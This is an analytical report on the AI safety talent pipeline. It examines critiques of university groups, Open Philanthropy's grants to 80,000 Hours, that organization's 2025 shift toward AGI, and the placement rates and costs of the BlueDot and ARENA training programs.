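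Other critics quoted in the Post objected to the choice of subject. Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, said the movement had hijacked the conversation about AI, drawing it away from harms that already exist, such as racist mortgage algorithms. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, agreed that these harms deserve a strong response. He said they come from the same underlying problem, AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended, and that Open Philanthropy had concentrated on risks that others neglected as speculative. He answered the charge that Open Philanthropy dismissed present harms, but not the charge that its money influenced which problems students heard about.

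### What the Centre changed

The Centre had started warning organizers before Banerjee resigned. *Potential Pitfalls in University EA Community Building*, based on a conference talk in early 2023, said that being too zealous, too open or too exclusionary could drive away talented people, and recommended discussions aimed at finding the truth.

McCurdy told Banerjee that when her team chose which groups to support, interviewers put counterarguments to applicants. Roughly the most common reason for rejection was that organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the arguments against them. Students now had to ask for the Centre's own stipends, which they had previously received by default, and the Centre was considering ending the stipends. It paid the full amount only at the end of a semester, once organizers had met its requirements.

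The Centre's training program for new groups still required little experience, with at least one organizer needing to have spent 25 hours with the movement's ideas. A commenter on Hawking's post doubted that this was enough for an organizer to answer difficult questions without sounding rehearsed. A member of the team replied that 25 hours was a minimum, that some people had become excellent organizers after a single introductory course, and that the team also screened applicants in other ways.

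These changes deal with organizers who repeat arguments they cannot defend. It is harder to tell whether the changes helped the students who left. Hawking had suggested finding out cheaply by offering pizza to people who had dropped out of a course in return for their opinions. McCurdy did not mention such a survey in her reply.

### Bergal on the harms

In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal wrote that capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting key ideas to a broad audience, alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving power to individuals who make the field worse. She called these effects real and material, but thought the benefits had probably been substantially larger, even counting the actions of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. She presented this as her own best guess, largely left out the arguments against it, and invited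 skeptics to discuss them with her in person.

Critics of student groups describe alienation more often than any other harm, and a rough calculation shows when it matters. Under the cautious guesses used earlier for the multiplier argument, a student group recruits two people in a year and changes the path of a quarter of them, which amounts to half a career. Putting off the 30 students whom the Cambridge organizer overheard would cancel that gain if one in 60 of them would otherwise have entered the field. That rate is much too high for ordinary students. About 17 people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had studied at Cambridge, which has some 12,000 undergraduates at any time. Even if the real number in the field were ten times as large, and all of them had been there at once, they would make up only about one student in 70.

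So a group can annoy many students at a fair without doing much harm, at least on this measure. The harm is greater if the people it puts off would have been much more likely than average to do valuable work, as Hawking claimed about independent-minded skeptics. Neither Hawking nor Bergal has the data to settle the question, because the funder's surveys would have missed most of the people groups had alienated.

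Bergal expected good results from efforts by "thoughtful, high-context individuals". A second-year student with 25 hours of reading does not obviously meet that description. She also says in the same essay that programs and events can influence careers even if they are not exceptionally good, and that this makes them a good bet for a wider range of people to run. A mediocre event may well persuade some people to change careers, but her condition about who runs it matters more for avoiding harm.

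### Complaints since 2025

Similar criticism has continued, though most of it is now about the Centre's overall strategy. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a 2026 forum post, argued that effective altruism had become more ideological and less interested in the truth, and that the Centre's focus on growth was a large part of the reason. In June 2026, a commenter on that post cited Hawking's. About two and a half years after the data scientist wrote, a reader with a similar background reported the same impression of uniform opinions and too much focus on students and AI safety.

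Kairos now funds most AI safety groups, and no former member of a group under it appears to have published an account like Banerjee's. That may be because the groups have improved, or because few members have had time to become disillusioned, since Kairos's program began in the fall of 2025 and Banerjee wrote more than a year after he joined. Some of the conditions he described remain. Georgia Tech's organizers, for example, have concluded that they should spend more of their time on a few promising students, as Banerjee did when he followed up with two of his five students.

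## 80,000 Hours: career advice and its turn to advanced AI

Student groups can rarely tell a member which job to take, so many of them have sent people to 80,000 Hours for free career advice. It started in 2011 and is named for the rough number of working hours in a career. Open Philanthropy has given it at least $39.4 million since 2017, and one in five respondents to the funder's 2023 survey put it among their top influences. For most of its history, 80,000 Hours ranked several world problems and helped people work on any of them. In March 2025, it decided to focus its new work on advanced AI.

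### How a reader becomes a placement

According to *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (80,000 Hours, 2026), the organization aims at English-speaking students and professionals, mostly aged 18 to 45, who have unusual ability and want to do good on a large scale. It also counts the language models these people consult as part of its audience. Most people first meet it through an article, a podcast episode, a video, an advertisement or a free book. It gave away about 32,000 books in 2024. The articles argue for a ranking of problems and describe jobs that address them. Readers who are persuaded can apply for a call with an adviser or go straight to the job board.

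In its *80,000 Hours review*, 80,000 Hours (2025) gave these figures for 2024:

| Program | What it offers | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Articles on problems and careers | 6.6 million visits, 157,000 hours of reading |
| Podcast | Long interviews with experts | 45 interviews, 375,000 hours of listening and watching |
| Advising | One-to-one calls | 9,444 applications, 1,317 calls |
| Job board | Selected vacancies | 5,498 vacancies, 961,519 clicks |
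| Headhunting | Lists of candidates for employers | 129 searches, 3,960 names sent |

On a call, the adviser helps the person think through their uncertainties and may introduce them to someone in the field, as happened with Neel Nanda. 80,000 Hours held one call for every seven applications in 2024, compared with nearly one for every three in 2020. People rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness, but the ratings don't show whether anyone changed jobs. In 2025, 80,000 Hours raised its standard for applicants, which cut the number of calls by about a fifth. It also began offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

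The job board lists positions that staff think would let people do good directly or build useful skills and contacts. Users apply to the employer themselves, so 80,000 Hours learns the result only if someone reports it. It knew of 142 people who found a position through the board in 2024, or one for about every 6,800 clicks. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, or one for about every 2,300 clicks. Some of these positions are fellowships, volunteer projects or grants.

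Through its headhunting service, 80,000 Hours takes a hiring manager's description of a role and sends back a list of people from its network. It ran the service from 2018 until January 2021, then paused it because advising looked more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because it now expected powerful AI sooner and wanted programs that produced results quickly. By mid-2025 it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference.

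In 15 cases that 80,000 Hours counted in 2025, the employer hired someone it had not been considering and who had not applied by another route. These cases are good evidence that the search changed who got the job, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's career, since the candidate may already have worked in AI safety and could have taken another job in the field.

### What the funder paid

Open Philanthropy's first grant to 80,000 Hours was meant to pay for several new staff, salary increases of about 30 percent and some advertising (Open Philanthropy 2017). To avoid funding the organization alone, Open Philanthropy planned that its next grant would be the smallest of three sums, one of which was the amount other donors gave in 2017. That turned out to be $510,000, as Open Philanthropy reported the following year.

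The grants soon outgrew this rule. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $4.8 million, about two-thirds of the $7.18 million income reported in 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* for that year. The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's own list, and most of the months come from grant pages such as Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* (2022) and Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2023)* (2023).

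| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | General support | $1,125,000 |
| 2018 | General support | $510,000 |
| 2019 | General support | $4,795,803 |
| February 2020 | General support | $3,457,284 |
| 2022 | General support | $1,250,000 |
| June 2022 | Marketing | $3,000,000 |
| 2023 | General support | $1,200,000 |
| April 2023 | Marketing | $2,492,000 |
| May 2023 | General support | $5,575,238 |
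| October 2023 | General support (two grants) | $4,250,000 |
| October 2023 | Marketing | $2,400,000 |
| October 2024 | General support | $6,600,000 |
| February 2025 | Marketing | $2,700,000 |

From 2022 to 2024 the grants came to $26.8 million, slightly more than the $26.1 million that 80,000 Hours spent in those years. The October 2024 grant probably paid mostly for spending in 2025. Excluding that grant, the funder covered about 77 percent of spending from 2022 to 2024.

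The answer is similar over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* (2026) puts all donations up to January 2026 at about £45 million. Coefficient Giving's listed grants come to roughly £30 million, or two-thirds of that, but the list is probably incomplete. An older version of *Our donors* gave a total of £30.9 million in May 2024, so donations rose by about £14 million after that. The two grants listed for that period account for only about £7 million, and no other donor has given more than £2 million in total. If Coefficient Giving gave most of the other £7 million or so, its share of all donations is closer to four-fifths.

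More than a quarter of the listed money went to marketing. In 2017 the funder gave $125,000 for the first year and planned about $375,000 for the second, which it would release only if the first year went well. In February 2025 it gave $2.7 million at once to extend the reach of the website, newsletter and advice service, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025).

A few months later, 80,000 Hours concluded that much of its advertising had not been worth the price. It had spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The results met its expectations on average, but an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 found that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

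The published figures fit that conclusion. Newsletter subscribers more than tripled between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024, from 170,725 to 562,535, while time spent on the website rose by only about 80 percent. 80,000 Hours deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result about a program its main funder had just renewed. But it did not publish the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how far the advertisements fell short.

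### Counting changed careers

Clicks and subscribers matter to the funder only if people end up in different jobs, so in its early years 80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes", meaning people who had changed their career plans because of its work. It then weighted these changes by how much good it expected each to do, producing "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". One point was supposed to equal the value of one Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Much smaller changes scored 0.1 and much larger ones 10.

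By November 2016 it claimed about 1,500 points since its founding, around 900 of them from that year, at an average cost of £472 a point. An invented group of 100 people shows how the method works:

| Rating | People | Points | Points after a stricter review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 54.5 |

At £472 a point, the 91 points cost about £43,000. The five people in the top category supply more than half of the points. A stricter reviewer might move two of those five down to a rating of 1. The reviewer might also decide that half of the 37 people now rated 1 would have made the same change anyway, and give them half the credit. The total would then fall to 54.5 points, and the cost per point would rise by two-thirds, to £788.

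Only the spending is on record. The rest depends on judgments about whether a plan really changed, how valuable the new career is, what the person would have done otherwise, and how a career change compares in value with the pledge.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant, did this kind of review by spot-checking documents about individual cases. He was fairly confident that at least half of the points represented something real and valuable. If only half did, each of those points cost £944. He broadly agreed with the middle ratings but thought the 10s deserved more and the 0.1s less, which would make the total depend even more on a few people. He still expected a good return.

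Open Philanthropy was blunter about how 80,000 Hours presented its results. It found some documents "salesy" and thought they gave 80,000 Hours more credit than was reasonable. It said that many of the biggest successes had come from personal networking, which would be hard to expand, and that 80,000 Hours had understated how much other parts of effective altruism had done or would have done a little later. Separating 80,000 Hours' contribution from that of other groups has not become any easier. For example, Nanda's story is one of the career changes that 80,000 Hours added to its website between 2023 and mid-2025, but a summer camp and a student group could also claim credit for it.

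80,000 Hours later adopted a finer unit, "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years". Evaluators estimate how many extra years of a person's most productive work came from the career change, then adjust for how much good the work does and how far in the future it lies. This unit captures the effect of entering the field two years early much better than a score of 0.1, 1 or 10 does, but it requires more guesses because evaluators must forecast the length of a career as well as its value.

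### Leaving Effective Ventures

Until 2025, 80,000 Hours was legally part of Effective Ventures, a charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism that housed several effective altruist organizations. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 caused problems for Effective Ventures that also affected 80,000 Hours. Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, temporarily went to run the British branch of Effective Ventures, and Brenton Mayer stood in for him. Lempel decided in October 2023 not to return, and Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours says that more than a year of temporary arrangements made ambitious long-term plans harder.

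80,000 Hours announced in December 2023 that it would leave, and did so on April 1, 2025. It now consists of two British bodies with separate boards that share one member. 80,000 Hours Limited runs the programs, and the 80,000 Hours Foundation takes donations and owns the intellectual property. The foundation became a registered charity on March 7, 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION*.

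When a reader asked why it needed two bodies, 80,000 Hours (2025) replied on the EA Forum that British regulators do not clearly regard all of its work as charitable. Its example was advising someone who is considering a job at a for-profit company, and a good deal of AI safety work takes place at such companies. Donations to a body that is not a charity are taxed less favorably, so the Foundation collects the money and pays only for work that is clearly charitable. 80,000 Hours hoped that splitting from its parent would give it more legal, financial and reputational independence. It is now independent of its parent but still gets most of its money from the same funder.

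### The turn to AGI

80,000 Hours (2025) announced its new direction on the EA Forum in March 2025, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people are paid for. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to research careers in other areas.

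80,000 Hours gave three reasons for narrowing its work. It thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for such systems, so people who entered the field soon could still influence what they decided. It also thought it was well placed to help more people enter the field.

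The decision affected the programs unevenly:

- **Articles:** Existing articles on subjects such as nuclear war and factory farming stayed online, though 80,000 Hours might promote them less. It would write almost nothing new on topics unrelated to AI, and do little or no research into other careers.
- **Job board:** It would go on listing other jobs but raise the bar for them. For global health, climate change and animal welfare it would rely more on outside evaluators, and might miss less established employers.
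- **Advising:** This changed least, because advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk.
- **Career guide:** 80,000 Hours went ahead with a new edition from Penguin Random House, due in late May 2026. It added two chapters on AI.

The word "unrelated" left some room for judgment. Staff would ask how much a piece of work helped AI go better, so an article on engineered pandemics could qualify if AI made such pandemics more likely.

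The website version of 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) now describes AGI as plausible "within the next decade", while the forum post says "by 2030". A footnote explains that the website also said "by 2030" through January 2026. 80,000 Hours then changed the wording because it had come to think AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

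Another difference arose when the post was adapted for a wider audience. The forum post has a section on whether "EA values" are still important, which concludes that they are. On the website, the section is about 80,000 Hours' own "core values", which effective altruism has influenced.

The later date weakens part of the argument. 80,000 Hours had told readers that a separate organization for AI would take too much time, given the urgency, but it may now have several more years. The rest of the case depends less on the date. On its 2026 strategy page, 80,000 Hours says only that AGI is likely by 2040 and possibly much sooner, an estimate it calls deliberately conservative so that the page will not go out of date. Its main reasons there are the size of the risk and the small number of people working on it, which it puts at a few thousand.

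### The objections

Most critics in the long discussion under the forum post accepted that AI was important. One who worked on AI full time was disappointed, and thought an organization that attracts people through a general wish to do good should not commit to one cause when the ranking of causes is so uncertain. According to the critic, a survey found that about 30 percent of effective altruists would not have joined the movement if it had not focused on their top cause.

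Another reader, in an exchange with 80,000 Hours (2025), wanted it to keep at least a small version of the old service under the old name and launch the AI work under a new one, because a smaller group would find it hard to rebuild thirteen years of reputation and search rankings. The reader also doubted that the change was best even for AI, since a world close to catastrophe would need people who had spent their careers on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

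The worry about reputation has some support. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. They had found 80,000 Hours before its turn to AI, when it looked open to several causes.

80,000 Hours answered that it had considered a second website and might still create one. But it had to decide what its existing staff should do, and it thought its main site didn't show how urgent AI was. It also said it would be strange for an organization that tries to identify the most pressing problem to hide its answer. Staff conceded that they might lose some of their old audience but hoped to gain others, such as older people who might be more motivated by urgency.

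In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours calls itself "cause-neutral", meaning that it would change its priorities if it stopped believing that AI mattered most. An organization can be neutral in this sense without offering what critics wanted, neutral advice to help undecided people choose a cause.

Student organizers had the most immediate problem. The Chicago organizer said the group already felt uncomfortable sending new members to 80,000 Hours for general advice because it leaned so heavily toward AI. The group would now probably stop, and did not know where else to send them. A former organizer there thought the calls had strongly attracted new members, even though 80,000 Hours granted them infrequently. Another reader feared that such referrals would now feel like a bait and switch.

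80,000 Hours suggested adding caveats about its own focus and offering members several advice services, such as Probably Good, which covers many causes. One commenter welcomed the change because students could now see where the advice led. I agree that students are better off knowing an adviser's opinions in advance, but this does not give them another adviser with the same experience.

Critics also objected to how 80,000 Hours handled the decision. It presented a settled strategy, so outsiders could comment only afterwards. Chana Messinger, a new staff member, defended it by saying it had discussed the change for more than a year, but that would also have given it time to prepare the groups that relied on it. One reader called the announcement insensitive and thought it made the decision look poorly considered, though the reader was sure that the decision was not. The head of the website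 team, who had reviewed the draft, wished in hindsight that it had shown more awareness of the downsides. 80,000 Hours said it had published its strategy partly so that others could plan around it.

Another concern is that the change suits 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Open Philanthropy made the later grants through its global catastrophic risks team, which now focuses mostly on AI. However, 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, before the first of these grants, and describes the 2025 decision as its own. The money may still have had some influence. A careers service that gave equal attention to global poverty would have had a harder time getting three-quarters of its budget from a team concerned with catastrophe. Open Philanthropy is also one of the employers on the job board, where 80,000 Hours discloses the relationship.

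### Jobs at OpenAI

In July 2024, before the pivot, Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He argued that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and recklessly. It had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling very capable AI but failed to provide it, and the team had broken up. It had also gotten departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Arnold accepted that some individuals might do good there, but he did not want effective altruist organizations to routinely supply the company with recruits.

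Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed with much of this and said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but he kept some of its listings. He said the board does not endorse employers, and that a particular job can be worth doing even if one dislikes the company's direction. 80,000 Hours had already narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and work directly on safety, dropping less closely related jobs.

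The narrower rule at least partly addresses the complaint that the board helped OpenAI build stronger AI, since a security engineer mainly protects a model from theft. It does less to address Arnold's main objection, that a company he considered untrustworthy should not get free recruitment help for any job. Barnes's claim that a listing is not an endorsement is also hard to defend, because 80,000 Hours describes the board as a selection of "impactful jobs", and users without inside knowledge of the companies will take a listing as at least a mild recommendation.

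80,000 Hours acknowledges in its 2025 strategy that people working at AI companies can do a great deal of accidental harm, and says they need to stay firmly committed to having a good effect. A job board or a single advising call can do little to ensure that they do.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours reached a much larger audience after the change, mainly through video. Its new YouTube channel opened in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. The film had 5.1 million views by the time of the 2025 review. By then, people had already spent more than twice as many hours reading, listening to and watching 80,000 Hours' work that year as in 2024.

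A reader had worked out that each such hour cost $14.90 in 2022 and $18 in 2024, so the video channel probably lowered the average sharply. The calculation is rough because it includes the cost of advising and the job board but leaves out the time people spend on them. An hour of YouTube may also be worth less, since 80,000 Hours suspects that its audience there is less engaged than elsewhere.

The job board provides the results most closely tied to actual careers. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes a survey of 91 employers. 80,000 Hours learned of about 181 new placements that it attributes to the board. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 21 percent of the top candidates, and the median employer rated the board 8 out of 10, as in 2024. Employers also reported more weak applicants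 than before.

These answers are better evidence than clicks, since employers know whom they hired. But half of the organizations gave no usable answer about their top candidates, and those that found the board useful may have been more likely to reply. The 181 placements are ones 80,000 Hours newly learned about, so some may date from before 2025. 80,000 Hours did not break them down by cause, so the figure cannot show whether the turn to AI brought more people into AI safety.

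Several other targets and plans changed during the half-year:

- The job board missed its target for clicks in the fourth quarter because the team was building a personal portal with job recommendations. A test of new ways to rank vacancies found that the existing one worked best.
- Headhunting moved away from full automation. Earlier in 2025 a language model had cut the staff time for a search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes, and the team had completed a record 100 searches in a quarter. It has since decided that a few excellent searches for top employers are worth more than many good ones, and that people should do them with AI's help.
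- The four advisers met their targets and planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026. The team also released a test version of a chatbot that helps people prepare for a call and explore jobs.
- Website visits fell during 2025 and the newsletter grew more slowly, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to its cut in marketing.

80,000 Hours grew from about 37 staff in 2024 to 50 by early 2026. Of these, 12 worked in career services, which now includes advising, the job board and headhunting, and 15 worked in operations. Some of the operations staff do work that Effective Ventures used to do.

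80,000 Hours has also replaced its long reviews with short half-yearly updates. Its *Organisational reviews* describes the earlier reviews as more in-depth, and in early September 2026 it still listed the update for late 2025 as the newest. 80,000 Hours warned that even the longer 2025 review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, because it had kept the review brief and found problems harder to write about clearly.

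## Courses and bootcamps: BlueDot Impact and ARENA

Someone who decides to work on AI safety often cannot yet do the work. Most people who finished Georgia Tech's introductory courses, for example, were not good enough for MATS. Open Philanthropy funded two organizations that teach people at this stage. BlueDot Impact runs short online courses and has taught thousands of people. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about 30 people at a time to London for up to five weeks of training in machine learning engineering.

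### BlueDot's courses

BlueDot is a nonprofit that started in 2022 and has offices in London and San Francisco. Its courses are free. Each week, participants read for two or three hours, then spend two hours online discussing the material in a group of about eight with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact also runs most courses in an intensive version, with about five hours of work a day for five days. In 2026 it listed these:

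| Course | Hours | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | Anyone; the usual starting point |
| Frontier AI Governance | 25 | People in policy, or considering it |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | People who know roughly how language models are trained |
| Biosecurity | 30 | Engineers, scientists and policy staff |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 | People who can code and want a first project |

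Many people drop out before the end, as they do in student groups. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reported that 67 percent of participants attended the eighth session and half completed a project. BlueDot rated 56 percent of the submitted projects as high quality. If everyone who completed a project submitted it, about 28 percent of participants produced a high-quality project. The same calculation gives 15 percent for the course that started in March, so the course had improved quickly.

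### What became of the 2022 class

BlueDot has published much fuller figures for the 2022 alignment course, which its founders ran while working for an effective altruism group in Cambridge. They received 450 applications, offered 342 places and spent £440 per student. About two years later, BlueDot looked up all 342 people online, sent them a survey, and found that 123 were working roughly full time on AI safety. Only 18 of them had been doing so when they got their places.

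The other 105 included 85 who already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The remaining 20 had other career plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

| People counted | Number | Share of 342 | Course spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety by early 2024 | 123 | 36% | about £1,200 |
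| Started doing so after getting a place | 105 | 31% | about £1,400 |
| Had no such plans when they applied | 20 | 6% | about £7,500 |

To its credit, BlueDot counted everyone it offered a place, including people who may never have attended and people who ignored the survey, but it did not say how many answered. The bigger problem is that the course began in the year ChatGPT came out and the field grew a lot over the next two years, so some of the 20 might have become interested anyway. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course, so the number of careers it changed could be higher or lower than 20.

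BlueDot could have done the same lookup for the 108 applicants it did not offer places. They were presumably weaker candidates, but they would have made a rough comparison group.

Only five people named the course, then called AGI Safety Fundamentals, in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. The survey was probably too early to include some of the 2022 class, but the low number fits BlueDot's finding that most of its successful students were already heading into the field.

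### The 25 percent claim

BlueDot Impact now advertises a different figure on its home page, saying that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. It also claims more than 10,000 alumni. Together, these figures would mean about 2,500 people in impactful roles, although the same page says that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well. In its course description *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot says that hundreds of the people it has trained now do this work, which would be between 2 and 10 percent of its alumni.

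These numbers would be consistent if "graduates" excludes most alumni, if the 25 percent covers only people who answered a survey, or if "impactful roles" includes jobs outside AI safety. BlueDot does not say which applies. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 training programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and criticized BlueDot for publishing no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. She also found that none of the 17 programs, including ARENA, had published a comparison with people who did not take part.

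Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, has argued that people sign up because they are already interested in the subject, so a course provider can never know which of their later steps it caused. This is true of any one student but too pessimistic about groups, especially for programs that reject most of their applicants.

### Redwood's bootcamps

ARENA took much of its method from Redwood Research, which ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with Lightcone in Berkeley in January 2022. Redwood's announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, invited applications for about 20 places, but 28 people took part. Buck Shlegeris designed the three-week curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day. They built many small things instead of replicating whole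 papers, because Shlegeris thought people learn faster when they find out quickly whether something works.

Redwood hired three of the bootcamp's 28 participants, or 11 percent, and made an offer to a fourth, who took a job elsewhere, according to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment*. But about two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job yet, so Redwood may have made offers to four of the nine or so people who were available, or more than 40 percent. Either percentage alone would give a misleading idea of how well the bootcamp worked.

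Redwood planned a second MLAB for about 40 people that August. The following winter it ran REMIX, which began with a week of similar training and continued with paid research into how language models work internally. Redwood acknowledged that it ran REMIX partly to train people and learn to manage a large project, since the research itself might not be very useful. Shlegeris worried most that Redwood had developed its methods on model behaviors that were unusually easy to explain.

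Critics later said that Redwood had brought in 30 to 50 junior people for REMIX and that many projects failed for lack of supervision. But the bootcamps helped other organizations hire. An employee of ARC Evals, now METR, said its biggest source of staff was people who had been through Redwood's programs or had applied to work there. At the time, that meant three employees and two people on trial, and the person who said this was friends with many people at Redwood.

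### ARENA's five weeks

ARENA started in 2023. Its second round, a six-week program that summer, combined material from MLAB with a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton. ARENA later moved to LISA, an office shared by several AI safety organizations.

The seventh round ran from January 5 to February 6, 2026. Participants rated their own skill out of 10 before and after the program, and estimated how long they would have taken to learn each subject alone:

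| Week | Subject | Before | After | Weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural networks | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Language models and how to study their inner workings | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | Tests for dangerous abilities and behavior | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | A project of their own, plus career talks | | | |

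ARENA received about 370 applications for this round. Applicants took a coding test, and ARENA interviewed the best. It chose 34 people, about 9 percent of applicants, but nine could not come. Four people from earlier rounds joined instead, making 29 participants. They included seven software engineers and seven people who were doing a doctorate or had recently finished one. Only one was an undergraduate.

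ARENA selected participants for their programming skill and their likelihood of working on safety instead of general AI development. The second criterion matters because the skills ARENA teaches are just as useful for making AI more powerful. ARENA tries to reduce the risk that participants will use them that way by advertising mainly to people who already know about AI safety, through channels such as the 80,000 Hours job board. As a result, most participants were probably already trying to enter the field. They rated their confidence that AI safety was right for them at 8.3 out of 10 before the program and 8.7 after it.

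All 29 participants answered the survey on the last day of the course. Four were in a hiring process for a technical AI safety job, and one of them said this was a direct result of attending. Another 24 were applying for full-time jobs or planned to, and one worked on alignment part time and did not want to do more. Nobody reported accepting a job, which is unsurprising so soon. ARENA has not published a later follow-up of this group, so there is no placement rate to compare with BlueDot's. ARENA's call for applicants to its seventh round listed places where earlier participants had gone, including MATS, Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but gave no numbers.

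### What a place costs

Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot at least $30 million and ARENA about $1.9 million:

| Date | For | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | ARENA | $18,800 |
| around May 2023 | ARENA, through its host Conjecture | $223,569 |
| May 2023 | ARENA, through AI Safety Support | $146,165 |
| June 2023 | BlueDot | £300,000 ($388,890) |
| July 2023 | BlueDot | £1,220,321 ($1,542,364) |
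| November 2023 | ARENA | £100,000 ($127,350) |
| July 2024 | ARENA | £245,895 ($318,272) |
| August 2024 | BlueDot, over two years | $2,468,511 |
| January 2025 | ARENA | £845,790 ($1,037,061) |
| probably 2025 | BlueDot, over three years | $25,649,888 |

The list omits a BlueDot grant from June 2022, which Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2023) mentions without an amount. The August 2024 grant was originally twice as large as listed. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact* (2024) gave it as $4,977,548, and Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*, a copy of the funder's database, shows the lower amount after a change in February 2025. The most likely explanation is that the much larger three-year grant replaced part of it. BlueDot says it has raised $35 million, so about six-sevenths of that came from Open Philanthropy.

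Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) describes the July 2024 grant, which probably paid for ARENA's fourth round. If it covered the whole round, the cost was about £7,450 for each of the 33 people who attended in person. The 2025 grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), seems to have paid for the next three rounds, which had 84 participants in total. That is about £10,000 per participant, or 23 times what BlueDot spent per student in 2022.

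BlueDot's courses probably cost more per student now than the £440 they cost in 2022. Its largest grant provides about $8.5 million a year. If BlueDot teaches 5,000 people a year, that is $1,700 each, roughly three times the 2022 figure, though some of the money also pays for other programs.

ARENA's participants thought they would have needed 9.4 weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught them in four. If saving that time were the only benefit, Open Philanthropy would have paid about £1,860 for each week saved, equivalent to £97,000 a year, which is a lot for someone who is still learning. The case for ARENA therefore depends on its other benefits. When ARENA asked 29 participants what had been most valuable, 14 mentioned skills, 12 mentioned personal connections and 12 mentioned confidence. They also rated the value of being at LISA at 9.9 out of 10. Some said they had never before been among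 people who shared their interest in AI safety.

### The same rate for two different programs

Suppose ARENA looked up the 29 participants in two years and found ten of them working on AI safety. Its placement rate would be 34 percent, almost the same as for BlueDot's 2022 class. How many careers ARENA had changed would depend on how many of the ten would have got there anyway. The two ARENA rows below are invented, apart from the number of participants and the cost:

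| Program | Participants | In the field later | Would have been anyway | Careers changed | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot 2022, on its own estimate | 342 | 123 | 103 | 20 | £7,500 |
| ARENA, if it matters a lot | 29 | 10 | 2 | 8 | £36,500 |
| ARENA, if it matters little | 29 | 10 | 8 | 2 | £146,000 |

Three of the 29 were already AI safety researchers when they arrived, so at least some of the ten would probably have worked in the field anyway. A program can raise its placement rate by admitting more people like them. BlueDot could do more good by admitting more people who had never considered the field, even if its placement rate fell, because it is most likely to change those people's careers.

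Even in the favorable case, ARENA would match BlueDot only if each career it changed were worth about five times as much as one changed by BlueDot. That is possible, because BlueDot counted everyone working on AI safety equally, while ARENA trains engineers who can build the tests and experiments that research groups need. The calculation also leaves out any speeding up of careers, which BlueDot claims for 85 people and ARENA may provide for most of its participants.

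Thomas-Walters also notes that a placement enlarges the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. ARENA describes the job market as highly competitive, so at least some of its participants probably take jobs that another strong applicant would have filled. A course that trains people for jobs with few good applicants would enlarge the field more, even with the same placement rate.

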